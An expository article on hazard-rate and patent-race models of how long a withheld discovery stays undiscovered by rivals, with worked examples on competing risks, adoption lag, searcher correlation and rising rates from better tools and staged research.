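# Race and hazard-rate models of how long a withheld discovery stays undiscovered by others

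## The question and the basic arithmetic of waiting times

When someone keeps a discovery secret, other people can still make it. Race models and hazard-rate models estimate how long that takes. They treat rediscovery as a random event whose rate depends on how many people are searching, what they spend and what tools they have. Economists use them to study patent races, in which firms compete to be first with an invention. Security researchers face the same question with software flaws, which a second person may find while the first is keeping them secret. The question also comes up in work on information hazards, the risks of spreading true information.

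Someone who withholds a discovery needs to know how long rivals will take to reach the same result. The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), for example, have chosen not to publish their methods for finding weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography. Ten years would leave time to repair whatever the discovery would break, but if rivals need only two weeks, secrecy achieves little and may do some harm, because the people who could have prepared get no warning.

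A *withheld discovery* is a result that its finder deliberately does not publish. *Rediscovery* occurs when someone who did not learn the result from the first finder later finds it too. A *searcher* is any person, firm, laboratory or AI system whose work could produce the discovery.

### Hazard rate and survival probability

The basic quantity is the *hazard rate*, written λ (lambda), which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Insurers and engineers have long used it to describe deaths and breakdowns. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares the hazard rate to the reading on a car's speedometer. A reading of 45 miles an hour gives the car's speed at this instant, and the car may speed up or slow down in the next.

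The simplest assumption is a *constant hazard*, a rate that stays the same over time. In any short interval dt, a secret that is still intact then has a chance of about λ × dt of ending. The *survival probability* S(t), the chance that the discovery is still unknown to rivals after time t, therefore shrinks by the same proportion every month. The curve that does this is

S(t) = exp(−λt),

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Statisticians call the resulting waiting time exponentially distributed.

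If λ is 1 a year, the secret has a 92% chance of lasting one month, 78% of lasting three months, 37% of lasting a year and 5% of lasting three years. So even at a rate of 1 a year, the chance of rediscovery within a year is only 63%.

NIST's handbook page *Exponential* gives two summary figures for this curve. The mean waiting time is 1/λ. The median, the time by which there is an even chance that the secret has ended, is ln 2/λ, or about 0.693/λ. At λ = 1 a year, the mean is twelve months and the median a little over eight. The mean is longer because a few secrets last a very long time. So if rediscovery takes a year on average, it is more likely than not to happen in less than a year.

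### Why a constant hazard has no memory

Suppose the secret has already lasted a year. The chance that it lasts a further time t is S(1 + t)/S(1) = exp(−λt), the same as it was at the start, and the expected remaining wait is still 1/λ. This property is called *memorylessness*, and the exponential is the only continuous waiting-time distribution that has it.

A constant hazard makes the arithmetic much easier, because the waiting time can be counted from the day of the first discovery. It makes no difference whether rivals had already been working on the problem for a decade or had started only a week earlier.

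Real searches may not have a constant hazard rate. NIST notes that cosmic-ray particles and Geiger counter ticks arrive at a constant rate, but researchers learn from their failures, and a rival who has finished half the work is closer to the result than one who has not begun. If a discovery takes several steps in sequence, the total time is generally not exponential, even when the time for each step is. The usual remedy is to divide time into intervals, each with its own constant rate. Survival then depends on the accumulated hazard. Two years at 0.5 a year followed by one year at 2 a year give an accumulated hazard of 3, so S is exp(−3), or about 5%.

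Memorylessness holds only for a known rate. If a finder is unsure whether λ is high or low, each quiet year is some evidence that it is low, because quiet years are more common when λ is low.

### Several ways for a secret to end

Rivals can get a result by rediscovering it or through a *leak*, which is any way of obtaining it from its finder. For example, they may steal it, hire someone who knows it or work it out from a product that uses it. Statisticians use the term *competing risks* when any of several events could end the wait.

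For independent events the rule is simple: the rates add. A secret survives to time t only if it has escaped rediscovery and also escaped a leak, so the two survival probabilities multiply, and

exp(−λ₁t) × exp(−λ₂t) = exp(−(λ₁ + λ₂)t).

When any number of independent events, such as discoveries by different searchers, each have an exponential waiting time, the wait for the first is also exponential, with a rate equal to the sum of their rates. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) uses this rule in a model of patent races to get the date at which a firm's earliest competitor finishes. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) is the closest existing treatment of withholding, though it concerns the release of AI models rather than of discoveries. It adds up separate rates for independent development, theft, leakage and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs).

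Suppose rediscovery has a rate of 0.6 a year and leaks have a rate of 0.4 a year. The combined rate is 1 a year, so the secret lasts one year on average. The chance that it ends through rediscovery rather than a leak is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4), or 60%.

If the finder now stops every leak, the secret's mean life rises to 1/0.6 years, or 20 months. The chance that rediscovery ends the secret within the first year also rises, from 38% to 45%, even though rivals are searching no harder, because leaks no longer end some secrets before rivals can find the result. *The Challenge of Time‐to‐Event Analysis for Multiple Events* (Schmeller, Erdmann and colleagues, 2026), a guide for medical researchers, makes the general point that the probability of one type of event depends on the hazards of all the types. The share of past secrets that ended in rediscovery is therefore a poor measure of how hard rivals were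 searching if many of the secrets leaked first.

The 45% figure describes a hypothetical world without leaks. Medical statisticians meet the same difficulty when they estimate deaths from one disease as if no other disease existed. According to *Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions*, such a figure can be read as a probability only if the causes are independent, and often they are not. There is good reason to doubt that leaks and discovery by others are independent, because a rumour that a result exists is a small leak that may also help searchers decide where to look.

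### Delay gained

The measure of what secrecy achieves is the *delay gained*, the time by which it postpones rivals' use of a result compared with publishing it. This differs from how long the secret lasts, because rivals could not use a published result immediately. They would have to read it, believe it, rebuild it and fit it into their own work. The time this would take is the *adoption lag*, written ℓ.

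Let T be the time at which rivals could use the result if the finder kept quiet. With publication they could use it at time ℓ, or at time T if their own work got them there first. Commey has the same structure for a released model: an actor gains effective use at min(T, ℓ), the smaller of the two times. Delay gained is the difference:

delay gained = T − min(T, ℓ),

which is T − ℓ if T is longer than the lag, and zero otherwise.

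With a constant hazard, memorylessness gives the average in two steps. The chance that the secret outlasts the lag is exp(−λℓ). If it does, the remaining wait from that moment averages 1/λ, as it always does. So

expected delay gained = exp(−λℓ)/λ.

With λ = 1 a year and ℓ = 3 months (0.25 years), the secret has a 78% chance of outlasting the lag, and the expected delay gained is 0.78 × 1 year, or a little over nine months. In the other 22% of cases secrecy gains nothing, because rivals would have had the result within three months anyway. The median delay gained is shorter, at about five months.

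Subtracting the lag from the mean wait gives a good approximation of the delay when rediscovery is slow compared with adoption. Here it gives nine months, which is nearly right. When the two take similar amounts of time, subtraction underestimates the delay because it counts cases in which rivals arrive within the lag as negative delays, when the true delay is zero. With a lag of one year and λ = 1, subtraction gives no delay, while the formula gives 0.37 years.

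The expected delay is very sensitive to λ. These figures keep the lag at three months.

| Hazard rate λ (per year) | Mean wait for rivals | Chance the secret outlasts the lag | Expected delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 48 months | 94% | 45 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 78% | 9.3 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 61% | 3.6 months |
| 4 | 3 months | 37% | 1.1 months |
| 12 | 1 month | 5% | 1.5 days |

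From the second row to the last, the rate rises twelvefold and the delay falls by a factor of nearly 190. Hiding a paper hardly slows rivals once they can find the result faster than they could absorb the paper.

Leaks belong in λ as well, since a stolen result ends the delay just as an independent discovery does. In the earlier example, leaks contributed 0.4 to the total rate of 1 a year. Perfect security would lower λ to 0.6 and raise the expected delay from 0.78 to 1.43 years, an increase of about eight months.

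The formula also assumes that rivals can use the result as soon as they rediscover it. That is reasonable for a training method they found by building it and watching it work, but less so for a theorem or a stolen document. If rivals also needed the full adoption lag after rediscovering the result, the lag would appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel, and the expected delay gained would be 1/λ, or one year in the worked case. For most discoveries, the expected delay probably lies between that figure and the one the formula gives.

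### Anyone ever, the first rival, a particular rival

"How long until others find it?" can mean at least three things, and the answers may be years apart.

A constant hazard above zero makes eventual rediscovery certain, as do the standard lifetime models in NIST. Yet some results may stay lost because nobody else would think to look, or because the field moves on. A model can allow for this by giving the result some chance, say 30%, of never being rediscovered, so that S(t) = 0.3 + 0.7 × exp(−λt). The mean wait is then infinite and useless as a guide, but the chance of rediscovery within a stated period, such as five years, is still meaningful.

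The sum of the rates describes the time until the first rival succeeds. That time matters most when any one rival could do the damage, or would publish the discovery.

The time until a particular rival succeeds depends on that rival's own rate, which is lower than the combined rate of all rivals. If there are five rivals, each with a rate of 0.2 a year, and no leaks, the first succeeds after one year on average, but any given one takes five years on average. Within the first year there is a 63% chance that somebody has the result and an 18% chance that a named rival does. A finder worried about one competitor can rely on the five-year average only if every rediscoverer also keeps quiet. If the first one publishes, and the others then need up to three months to adopt the result, the average wait for the named rival drops to about 1.2 years.

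These figures also hold only if the five searches are independent. If all five rivals are waiting for the same new tool, and each finds the result on the day the tool appears, they all finish together, after an average wait of five years. Commey lists this among the limits of the exponential model, which assumes there are no such common shocks.

Rivals need separate rates because secrecy delays some of them more than others. In his baseline, Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries obtain a substitute for a withheld AI model at a rate of 0.95 a year, and that the scattered population of defenders does so at a rate of 0.70. These rates, which are illustrative rather than measured, give mean waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. With a three-month adoption lag for both groups, the formula for delay gained gives about ten months for the adversaries and more than fourteen for the defenders. Secrecy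 would therefore delay the defenders, whom it was meant to protect, longer than the adversaries.

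## How the number of searchers and their spending set the rate

A rival's hazard rate depends on how much it spends on the search, which depends partly on how many others are searching. Around 1980, several economists modelled this for patent races in which the winner takes the whole reward. Their models show how the rate changes when searchers enter, leave or get more money, but they cannot give the rate for a particular discovery.

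### What a firm expects to gain from a race

In Loury's model, a firm that spends x has a constant hazard rate h(x). Spending nothing gives a rate of zero, and beyond some point each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The hazard rates of the firm's rivals add up to a. V is the value of the prize on the day of discovery, although Loury used V for a yearly flow of profits. The firm discounts future money at a rate r. At r = 0.1 a year, a dollar due in a year is worth about 90 cents today.

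To win at time t, the firm needs two things to happen. Nobody may have succeeded before t, which has probability exp(−(h+a)t), and the firm must then succeed in the next short interval dt, which has probability h × dt. Discounting multiplies the prize by exp(−rt). Adding up over all possible dates gives

V × h × ∫ exp(−(h+a+r)t) dt = V·h/(h+a+r),

because the area under the curve exp(−kt) is 1/k. Loury has the firm pay x once, at the start, as it might for a laboratory. Its expected payoff is therefore

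V·h/(h+a+r) − x.

Without discounting, the fraction would be h/(h+a), the firm's chance of winning. Discounting reduces the expected prize as much as one more rival with a hazard of r would.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed one assumption. Their firm pays x per year for as long as the race lasts, as it would pay salaries. It pays at time t only if nobody has yet succeeded, so its expected discounted cost is x × ∫ exp(−(h+a+r)t) dt, or x/(h+a+r). The payoff becomes

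(V·h − x)/(h+a+r).

Lee and Wilde also allow for a fixed cost of entry, which would come off this figure.

### Why more rivals can lower or raise a firm's spending

This small change in how firms pay reverses one of Loury's main results. As the number of firms grows, each firm spends less in his model but more in Lee and Wilde's.

Suppose two firms each have a hazard of 0.5 a year, and ignore discounting. Each wins half the time. If one of them adds 0.01 to its hazard, its chance of winning rises by about 0.5 percentage points. In a race between five such firms, the same addition raises a firm's chance by 0.32 points. In Loury's model the extra hazard costs the same in both races, so a firm buys less of it in the more crowded one.

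In Lee and Wilde's model, the firm pays for a higher hazard rate only until some firm succeeds, which takes a year on average with two firms and 0.4 years with five. Going from two firms to five therefore cuts the expected cost of raising the hazard rate by 60% but the benefit by only 36%, so the firm spends more per year.

The same logic appears in the condition for the firm's best choice. Write h′(x) for the extra hazard that one more dollar buys, and W for the value of the firm's place in the race, which is the whole payoff above. The firm does best when

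1/h′(x) = V − W.

A firm that succeeds wins the prize, V, but ends the race and so gives up W, the value of its place in it. More rivals lower W, so each firm loses less by finishing quickly.

In both Loury's model and Lee and Wilde's, the first discovery comes sooner when more firms are searching. In Lee and Wilde's model, each firm also searches harder as others join. In Loury's, each firm searches less, but a newcomer adds more to the total rate of discovery than the other firms remove by cutting back, provided that firms cut back only a little when one of them spends more.

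### A numerical case

Suppose the prize is worth $100 million, the discount rate is 0.1 a year, and a firm that spends x million dollars has a hazard rate of √(x/50). Spending $12.5 million then gives a hazard rate of 0.5, and spending $50 million gives a rate of 1. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) uses a cost function of this form, in which doubling the hazard rate quadruples the cost.

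If all n firms are alike, each faces rivals with a total hazard of (n−1)h. Loury's condition for the best choice is then

h × (nh + 0.1)² = (n−1)h + 0.1,

and for two firms the solution is h = 0.50. Lee and Wilde's condition for two firms is 1.5h² − 0.9h − 0.1 = 0, which gives h = 0.70. The table extends this to larger races.

| Number of firms | Loury: hazard per firm | Loury: one-off spending per firm | Loury: mean wait for first discovery | Lee and Wilde: hazard per firm | Lee and Wilde: yearly spending per firm | Lee and Wilde: mean wait for first discovery |
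|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | $12.4m | 12 months | 0.70 | $24.2m | 8.6 months |
| 5 | 0.39 | $7.7m | 6.1 months | 0.89 | $39.7m | 2.7 months |
| 10 | 0.30 | $4.4m | 4.1 months | 0.95 | $44.9m | 1.3 months |

Going from two firms to ten cuts the wait by about two thirds in Loury's model and by 85% in Lee and Wilde's. But Loury's result about individual spending holds only from the second firm onward. In this example, a firm with no rivals would choose a hazard of 0.40, and adding a competitor raises that to 0.50.

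The two spending columns measure different things, a single payment and a yearly rate, and Vickers warns against reading them as simple opposites. In Lee and Wilde's model, firms spend faster when there are more of them but also stop sooner, so in this example the average total outlay per firm falls from $17.4 million with two firms to $8.9 million with five. Real laboratories pay for equipment at the start and for staff as they go. Vickers combined both kinds of cost in one model and found that extra rivals could raise or lower a firm's effort.

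Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, studied much the same race as Loury but simplified it by assuming that each firm ignores its own effect on the total rate. In the numerical case, this assumption would give a mean wait of 8.8 months with two firms, compared with 12 months in the full calculation. With five firms, the figures are 5.5 and 6.1 months, so the assumption causes a much smaller error when there are more firms.

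Dasgupta and Stiglitz concluded that competition in research speeds up innovation, possibly beyond what is best for society. Loury also found that firms spend too much, because each counts the whole prize as a gain even when a rival would soon have made the discovery anyway. In the two-firm case, a single owner maximizing the joint profit of both laboratories would choose a hazard of 0.26 for each, and the first discovery would take 23 months. The same laboratories find the result almost twice as fast when they compete. Estimating how quickly a field will rediscover a secret therefore requires knowing both how many laboratories it has and whether they are rivals or partners.

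Dividing the same money among more searchers can also raise the hazard. With the square-root rule, one laboratory with $40 million has a hazard of 0.89, while four independent laboratories with $10 million each have a combined hazard of 1.79. Doubling every budget raises the total rate by 41%, but doubling the number of laboratories, each with the same budget as before, doubles it. The advantage of dividing the money depends on small projects being viable. Loury allows for returns that increase at low levels of spending, and if a discovery needs a $30 million machine, four laboratories with $10 million each may have no chance at all.

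Experimental work gives some support to the prediction about the number of searchers. Isaac and Reynolds (1988), in *Appropriability and Market Structure in a Stochastic Invention Model*, had people play a random invention race in the laboratory, and larger groups did more research in total. This is good evidence that people respond to the incentives in the model, but much weaker evidence about how fast real research finds things, because the experiment's rules fixed the link between spending and discovery.

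### From the race to a withheld discovery

Patent-race models usually give the time to the first success. A finder who withholds a discovery has already had that success and needs to know how long the second will take. The finder has stopped searching, but the others continue because they do not know that anyone has succeeded.

Suppose five equal, independent searchers each have a hazard of 0.1 a year. Their total rate is 0.5, so the first success takes 2 years on average. Four searchers then remain, with a total rate of 0.4, so the next success takes another 2.5 years on average. It has a 33% chance of coming within one year and a 50% chance of coming within 21 months.

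With n equal searchers, the wait between the first and second discoveries is n/(n−1) times as long as the wait for the first. That makes it 5% longer with twenty searchers and twice as long with two. A lone searcher has no rival who could repeat the discovery. If every later finder also keeps quiet, each wait is longer than the one before. In the five-searcher case, the third discovery takes a further 3.3 years, the fourth another 5 and the fifth another 10.

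Searchers are seldom equal, and the fastest is the most likely to finish first. Suppose one laboratory has a hazard of 0.3 per year and four others have 0.05 each. The total is still 0.5, and the first success still takes 2 years on average. In 60% of cases the large laboratory succeeds first, which leaves a total rate of 0.2 and an average further wait of 5 years. In the other 40%, a small laboratory succeeds first and the average further wait is 2.2 years. The overall average further wait is 3.9 years, compared with 2.5 years for equal searchers. A finder knows which laboratory it is, so it can calculate the expected wait from the sum of the other laboratories' rates.

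In the numerical example, when one of five firms in Loury's model succeeds secretly, the other four have already paid for their research, so their hazards stay at 0.39 a year each and the next discovery takes 7.6 months on average. In Lee and Wilde's model, the remaining firms could change their spending, but they have no reason to if they still believe they are in a five-firm race, and the average wait is 3.4 months.

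Thompson and Kuhn (2017) point out in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?* that patent races also sometimes continue after somebody has won. The US patent office normally keeps an application confidential for at least 18 months after filing, so a competitor can go on working without knowing that it has lost. They looked for pairs of applications filed at nearly the same time, in which the examiner had rejected claims in the later one because the earlier one already covered them, and found that 10–11% of all patents were in such a race. A second success soon after the first is therefore fairly common, at least for inventions that firms think worth patenting. The figure leaves out races in which the loser gave up early or never filed.

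A winner-takes-all prize fits a secret less well than a patent, because a second finder can often use a withheld result too and may even be able to patent it. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, notes that without exclusive rights an invention is usually worth less to each firm as more competitors can invent it independently. If searchers expect to share the prize, adding more of them may reduce each one's effort more than Loury's model predicts.

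### Whether anyone can be ahead

Under a constant hazard, a firm's past work gives it no advantage. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, objected that such a contest is hardly a race, because no firm can pull ahead. Vickers acknowledges the same limitation in the models he uses, since past effort counts in a real race.

Fudenberg and colleagues modeled two competing firms, each with a hazard rate that rises with the time it has spent on research. One firm starts slightly earlier. The project would be profitable for one firm alone but would lose money if both pursued it to the end. The later firm drops out immediately, however small the other's head start, because it foresees what would happen if both continued. The early starter would be the first to gain enough experience to make continuing worthwhile even against a competitor.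 From then on it would never quit, and the later firm would have to give up, losing the money it had spent.

This result depends on the follower having no way to overtake. In a second version of the model, research has two stages, and a firm that is behind may stay in the race because it could get lucky and finish the first stage before its rival. In a third version, firms move forward one or two steps each period and learn of each other's progress one period late. They compete hard when they are level. A firm one step behind sometimes tries to catch up, and a firm two or more steps behind quits.

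A list of laboratories able to search for a withheld discovery may therefore overstate the number that are searching. If the others knew that the finder was far ahead, they may have already stopped, and rediscovery could take much longer than the sum of their possible rates implies. But a rival that is still searching may be close to success. A rival with a constant hazard of 0.1 a year is always ten years from success on average and has a 9.5% chance of success in the next year. If its work instead has two stages, each with a hazard of 0.2 a year, it also starts ten years from success on average, but its chance in the first year is only 1.8%. Once it completes the first stage, its chance in the next year rises to 18%. The constant hazard averages over the two stages, so it overstates the chance of success in the next year for a rival starting the first stage and understates it for one in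 the second.

Experiments differ on whether followers invest less than leaders. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) tested a step-by-step race on pairs of laboratory subjects, adding a rule that let each player learn something from the other's research. Effort was highest when the players were level and lowest among followers, as the step-by-step model predicts. In an earlier experiment that they review, Zizzo (2002) used a different race model and found that leaders did not invest more than followers. Theoretical results are also mixed. Gilbert describes simulations by Doraszelski in which a leader relies on the knowledge it already has and spends less, while the follower works harder to catch up.

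Thompson and Kuhn found many real races that ran well into the development stage, so a small head start evidently does not always make rivals quit. But their method could not detect firms that quit early, so it provides little evidence of how often that happens. A constant hazard is a reasonable first approximation for a finder who knows nothing about rivals' progress, but it becomes a poor one if the finder has good evidence that a particular rival is close to the discovery or has abandoned the subject.

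### Searchers who try the same things

Adding hazard rates also requires searchers to be independent, meaning that knowing whether one succeeded doesn't change the probability that another did. Even then, the chance that at least one succeeds is less than the sum of their individual chances, although their hazard rates add exactly. A searcher with a hazard rate of 0.1 per year has a 9.5% chance of success within a year. Five such searchers have a 39% chance that at least one succeeds, which is less than five times 9.5% because in some years more than one of them would have succeeded.

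When searchers overlap, the rates themselves no longer add up. Five teams that read the same papers and try the same ideas in the same order are doing much of the same work five times. Vickers put this into a formula. Let ρ be a measure of correlation that runs from 0, for independent searchers, to 1, for searchers who duplicate each other completely. For n equal searchers with a hazard of x each, the total rate before the first success is

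n^(1−ρ) × x.

When ρ = 0, the total rate is the usual sum of the searchers' individual rates. When ρ = 0.5, it grows with the square root of the number of searchers, so doubling the rate takes four times as many searchers. When ρ = 1, adding searchers does not raise the rate.

It would be natural to conclude that overlap also protects a secret, but here the second success behaves differently from the first. Vickers's formula covers any group of searchers, so it also gives the chance that no more than one of them has succeeded by a given date. From that one can work out the mean further wait for the second success:

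(n/x) × [1/(n−1)^(1−ρ) − 1/n^(1−ρ)].

For five searchers with a hazard of 0.1 each, the results are as follows.

| Correlation ρ | Mean wait for the first success | Mean further wait for the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 years | 2.5 years |
| 0.5 | 4.5 years | 2.6 years |
| 0.75 | 6.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 0.9 | 8.5 years | 1.0 year |
| 1 | 10 years | 0 |

Overlap makes the group slower to find anything. But if searchers are using similar approaches and one of them makes the discovery, the others are probably close to making it too. At moderate correlation these two effects nearly cancel out, and the wait for rediscovery hardly changes. At high correlation the second effect is much stronger, so a discovery that took a field more than eight years to make may stay secret for only a year. Applying the formula for the total rate to the four remaining searchers would miss this effect and give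 a wait of 8.7 years at ρ = 0.9.

Some overlap between teams' work is likely. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) call the usual assumption of independence unsatisfactory and consider perfect correlation just as bad. They note that scientists share most of their knowledge, including the list of open problems and many of the ways to attack them, so several teams often make the same discovery separately. Each team also wants to be the winner, while society needs only one team to succeed, no matter which. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, this leads rivals to choose projects that are more alike than would be best for society. AI systems trained on similar data may overlap even more than human teams do.

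Valuable problems also attract more searchers. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) illustrates this with two researchers who can work on the same problem or on different ones. Suppose that one researcher has a 30% chance of solving either problem and that two working independently on the same one have a 51% chance between them. If they share the expected reward equally, both will choose the more valuable problem once it is worth 1.18 times as much as the other. Society would do better if they worked on different problems until that ratio reached 1.43. The results most worth withholding are therefore likely to have more searchers than their difficulty alone would suggest, although each additional searcher raises the chance of discovery by less than the one before.

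Correlation can also be negative. Dasgupta and Maskin mention basic research in which only one approach is right and nobody knows in advance which. If five teams try five different approaches and one of these must work, one team is right from the start. Once that team has succeeded and kept quiet, the other four won't find the result until they change their approach. A finder who took an unusual approach could then keep the secret for much longer than 2.5 years, while one who took the obvious next step should expect others to find it sooner.

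## Rates that rise as computing power, tools and partial results accumulate

Rivals get better at searching over time as they buy faster computers, somebody releases a useful tool, or a new paper solves part of the problem. Each of these is an *enabling input*, something that makes a discovery easier to reach. As inputs improve, a secret becomes less likely to last another year, even if nobody new joins the search. A model with a constant hazard rate leaves out this effect.

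For a rate that changes continuously, the accumulated hazard introduced earlier becomes an integral, called the *cumulative hazard* and written Λ(t):

Λ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds, and S(t) = exp(−Λ(t)).

The chance that someone else has made the discovery is 50% when the cumulative hazard Λ reaches ln 2 (about 0.69) and 90% when it reaches ln 10 (about 2.3). At a constant rate λ, Λ equals λt after time t. If the rate rises from that level, Λ reaches both values sooner.

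### A rate that grows steadily

Suppose the rate starts at λ₀ and grows by the same proportion every year:

λ(t) = λ₀ × exp(gt).

Actuaries have long used this curve, the Gompertz law, for human deaths. Adding up the rate gives Λ(t) = λ₀ × (exp(gt) − 1)/g. Setting this equal to ln 2 and solving for t gives the median wait:

median = ln(1 + g × ln 2/λ₀)/g.

Putting ln 10 in place of ln 2 gives the 90th percentile, the time by which nine secrets in ten have ended.

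If the rate starts at 0.4 a year and g = 0.69, it doubles every year. The median wait is then 1.1 years, compared with 1.7 years at a constant rate of 0.4. The 90th percentile falls much further, from 5.8 years to 2.3, because the rate has more time to grow during longer waits. In either case, one secret in ten ends within about three months.

| Time for the rate to double | Median, λ₀ = 0.4 | 90th percentile, λ₀ = 0.4 | Median, λ₀ = 0.04 | 90th percentile, λ₀ = 0.04 |
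|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.7 years | 5.8 years | 17 years | 58 years |
| 2 years | 1.4 years | 3.2 years | 5.6 years | 8.8 years |
| 1 year | 1.1 years | 2.3 years | 3.7 years | 5.4 years |
| 6 months | 0.9 years | 1.6 years | 2.3 years | 3.2 years |

The right-hand columns are for a discovery that is ten times harder to find at the outset. With a constant rate, the median time until someone else finds it is ten times as long. If the rate doubles every year, the median is only about three times as long, and another tenfold increase in difficulty would add just over three years. So in a fast-growing field, a mistake about today's rate matters less than it would with a constant rate, and a mistake about growth matters more.

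The average wait for rediscovery falls from 2.5 years to 1.2, and it now shortens as the secret ages. After a year without rediscovery, the average remaining wait is about nine months, down from fifteen at the start. With an adoption lag of three months, secrecy gains an expected delay of about 12 months, compared with 27 months at a constant rate of 0.4 per year.

The hazard rate can grow more slowly than the inputs that drive it. If it rises with the square root of computing power, and computing power doubles every six months, the rate doubles every year and g = 0.69. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of AI development in two rival countries, assumes the same square-root relationship and doubling time, but applies them to the speed of progress rather than to a hazard rate. The growth need not last long to have most of its effect. In the worked case, 82% of secrets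 end within two years, so stopping the growth then would affect only the remaining 18%.

### When a prerequisite is missing

Some discoveries cannot be made until a particular instrument, dataset or computer exists. Their hazard rate is zero until some date τ and positive afterwards. If an experiment needs four times the computing power that any rival has, and rivals' computing power doubles every six months, no rival can repeat the experiment for a year. Relying on the whole year would be risky, because somebody may find a way to get the same result with less computing power.

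The date when the prerequisite arrives may be uncertain. Suppose a necessary tool appears after two years on average, and five rivals then each have a hazard of 0.4 a year. Their total rate is 2 a year, so the first succeeds on average six months after the tool appears, or 2.5 years from the start. With ten rivals the average is 2.25 years. Doubling the number of rivals shortens the wait by only a tenth, because most of it is spent waiting for the tool. If the rivals could all start now, doubling their number would halve the wait. A finder in this position would learn more from tracking the tool's development than from counting rivals.

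How much time secrecy gains depends on whether rivals need the tool to use the result as well as to discover it. If they need it only for the discovery, as when a very large experiment reveals a technique that takes few resources to use, publication would give them the technique long before they could have found it. With a three-month adoption lag, secrecy gains about 27 months. If they also need the tool to use the result, publication doesn't help them until the tool exists, and secrecy gains at most the roughly six months they would then spend searching.

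### Discoveries that need several stages

A search may also have to pass through stages, each of which opens the next. Suppose a discovery takes 2.5 years on average. In a one-stage search the hazard is 0.4 a year throughout. In a two-stage search with the same average, each stage has a hazard of 0.8, and the chance that the searcher has not yet finished is

S(t) = exp(−0.8t) × (1 + 0.8t).

The hazard of finishing starts at zero, because nobody can complete the second stage before the first. It passes 0.4 after fifteen months and then climbs towards 0.8, as the searcher becomes more likely to have reached the second stage.

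| Number of equal stages | One in ten finished by | Half finished by | Nine in ten finished by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 1.7 years | 5.8 years |
| 2 | 8 months | 2.1 years | 4.9 years |
| 5 | 15 months | 2.3 years | 4.0 years |

Very short and very long waits both become rarer as the number of stages increases. With a three-month lag, the expected delay gained is about 27 months for both one stage and two. But the risk that secrecy achieves nothing, because rivals succeed within the lag, falls from 9.5% with one stage to 1.8% with two. A finder who needs a few guaranteed months, perhaps to repair something, is therefore safer if the discovery took several hard steps.

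With several searchers, dividing the work into stages also shortens the wait for the second discovery relative to the wait for the first. In the earlier example of five equal searchers, each needing ten years on average, the first success took 2 years and the next a further 2.5. If they start together and the work has two equal stages, the first success takes 3.5 years, because a very early success now requires luck in both stages, and the next takes a further 2.6. By the time one searcher finishes, some of the others have usually completed the first stage. So the time a field took to make a discovery can overstate how long it will take to repeat it, even when the searchers work independently.

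Partial results speed up rediscovery of a secret most when they become public. In the two-stage race that Fudenberg and colleagues studied, a firm's rivals learn immediately that it has finished the first stage, but not how. If somebody published the method for the first stage, every searcher still working on it could move straight to the second. In the single-searcher case above, this would cut the average remaining wait from 2.5 years to 1.25. A finder that withholds the last step but publishes the one before can speed up rediscovery of its own secret in the same way.

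### Knowledge that builds up with past work

In the early models of patent races, accumulated progress does not raise the rate of discovery. Reinganum (1981), in *Dynamic games of innovation*, and Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, let firms change their effort at every moment, whereas firms in Loury's model choose it once. The earlier paper treats research findings as shared by everyone, and the later one treats them as private. Firms in the later model accumulate knowledge, but each new piece is equally likely to bring success, so the hazard depends only on how fast a firm is learning now.

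The rate still rises over time because firms work harder. Reinganum holds the prize's present value constant, so its value when won grows at the interest rate, while the cost of research stays the same. If the firms face no deadline, each one's hazard grows at exactly the discount rate, which gives the exponential formula with g = r. At a discount rate of 0.1 a year, the hazard takes nearly seven years to double. Economic incentives alone produce much slower growth than cheap computing power could.

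Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, made past work count directly. In his model a firm's hazard is

h = αu + βz^ψ,

where u is its current effort and z is its stock of knowledge. The constants α and β set how much each contributes, and ψ sets whether extra knowledge adds less and less (below 1) or more and more (above 1). Knowledge grows with effort, and some of it is lost each year as staff leave and forget. With β = 0, the model reduces to Reinganum's.

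Suppose a laboratory keeps its effort steady, its current work gives it a hazard of 0.1 a year, and each past year of work adds 0.2. A laboratory that begins today has a median wait of 2.2 years for the discovery. One that began three years ago has a hazard of 0.7 and a median wait of under eleven months. If laboratories lose knowledge at 20% a year, the figure Doraszelski uses in his main examples, the hazard levels off at 1.1 and the new laboratory's median wait becomes 2.3 years. A finder who knows when its rivals began can estimate how long they will take much better than one who knows only how many rivals there are.

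The firms in Doraszelski's model vary their effort, however. The follower outspends the leader whenever each addition to knowledge raises the hazard by the same amount. In one simulation, the leader starts with one and a half times the stock of knowledge at which firms eventually settle, and the follower starts with none. The follower wins only 14% of races that end almost at once, but 28% of all races. If each addition to knowledge raises the hazard by more than the last, a firm that is far behind can at first spend less than the leader.

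Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, reached the opposite conclusion for a two-stage race. In their model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both speed up if the follower draws level. The two models differ in how past work affects the value of current effort. In a staged race, finishing one stage makes effort on the next more valuable. In Doraszelski's model, accumulated knowledge can produce the discovery with no further effort, so it partly replaces current spending. His example is a laboratory that grows bacterial cultures, where experiments already under way may succeed whatever the laboratory does next. He acknowledges that if knowledge helped only in combination with current effort, the leader's effort would rise relative to the follower's. Most research probably needs that combination, because knowledge leads to a discovery only when someone is using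 it.

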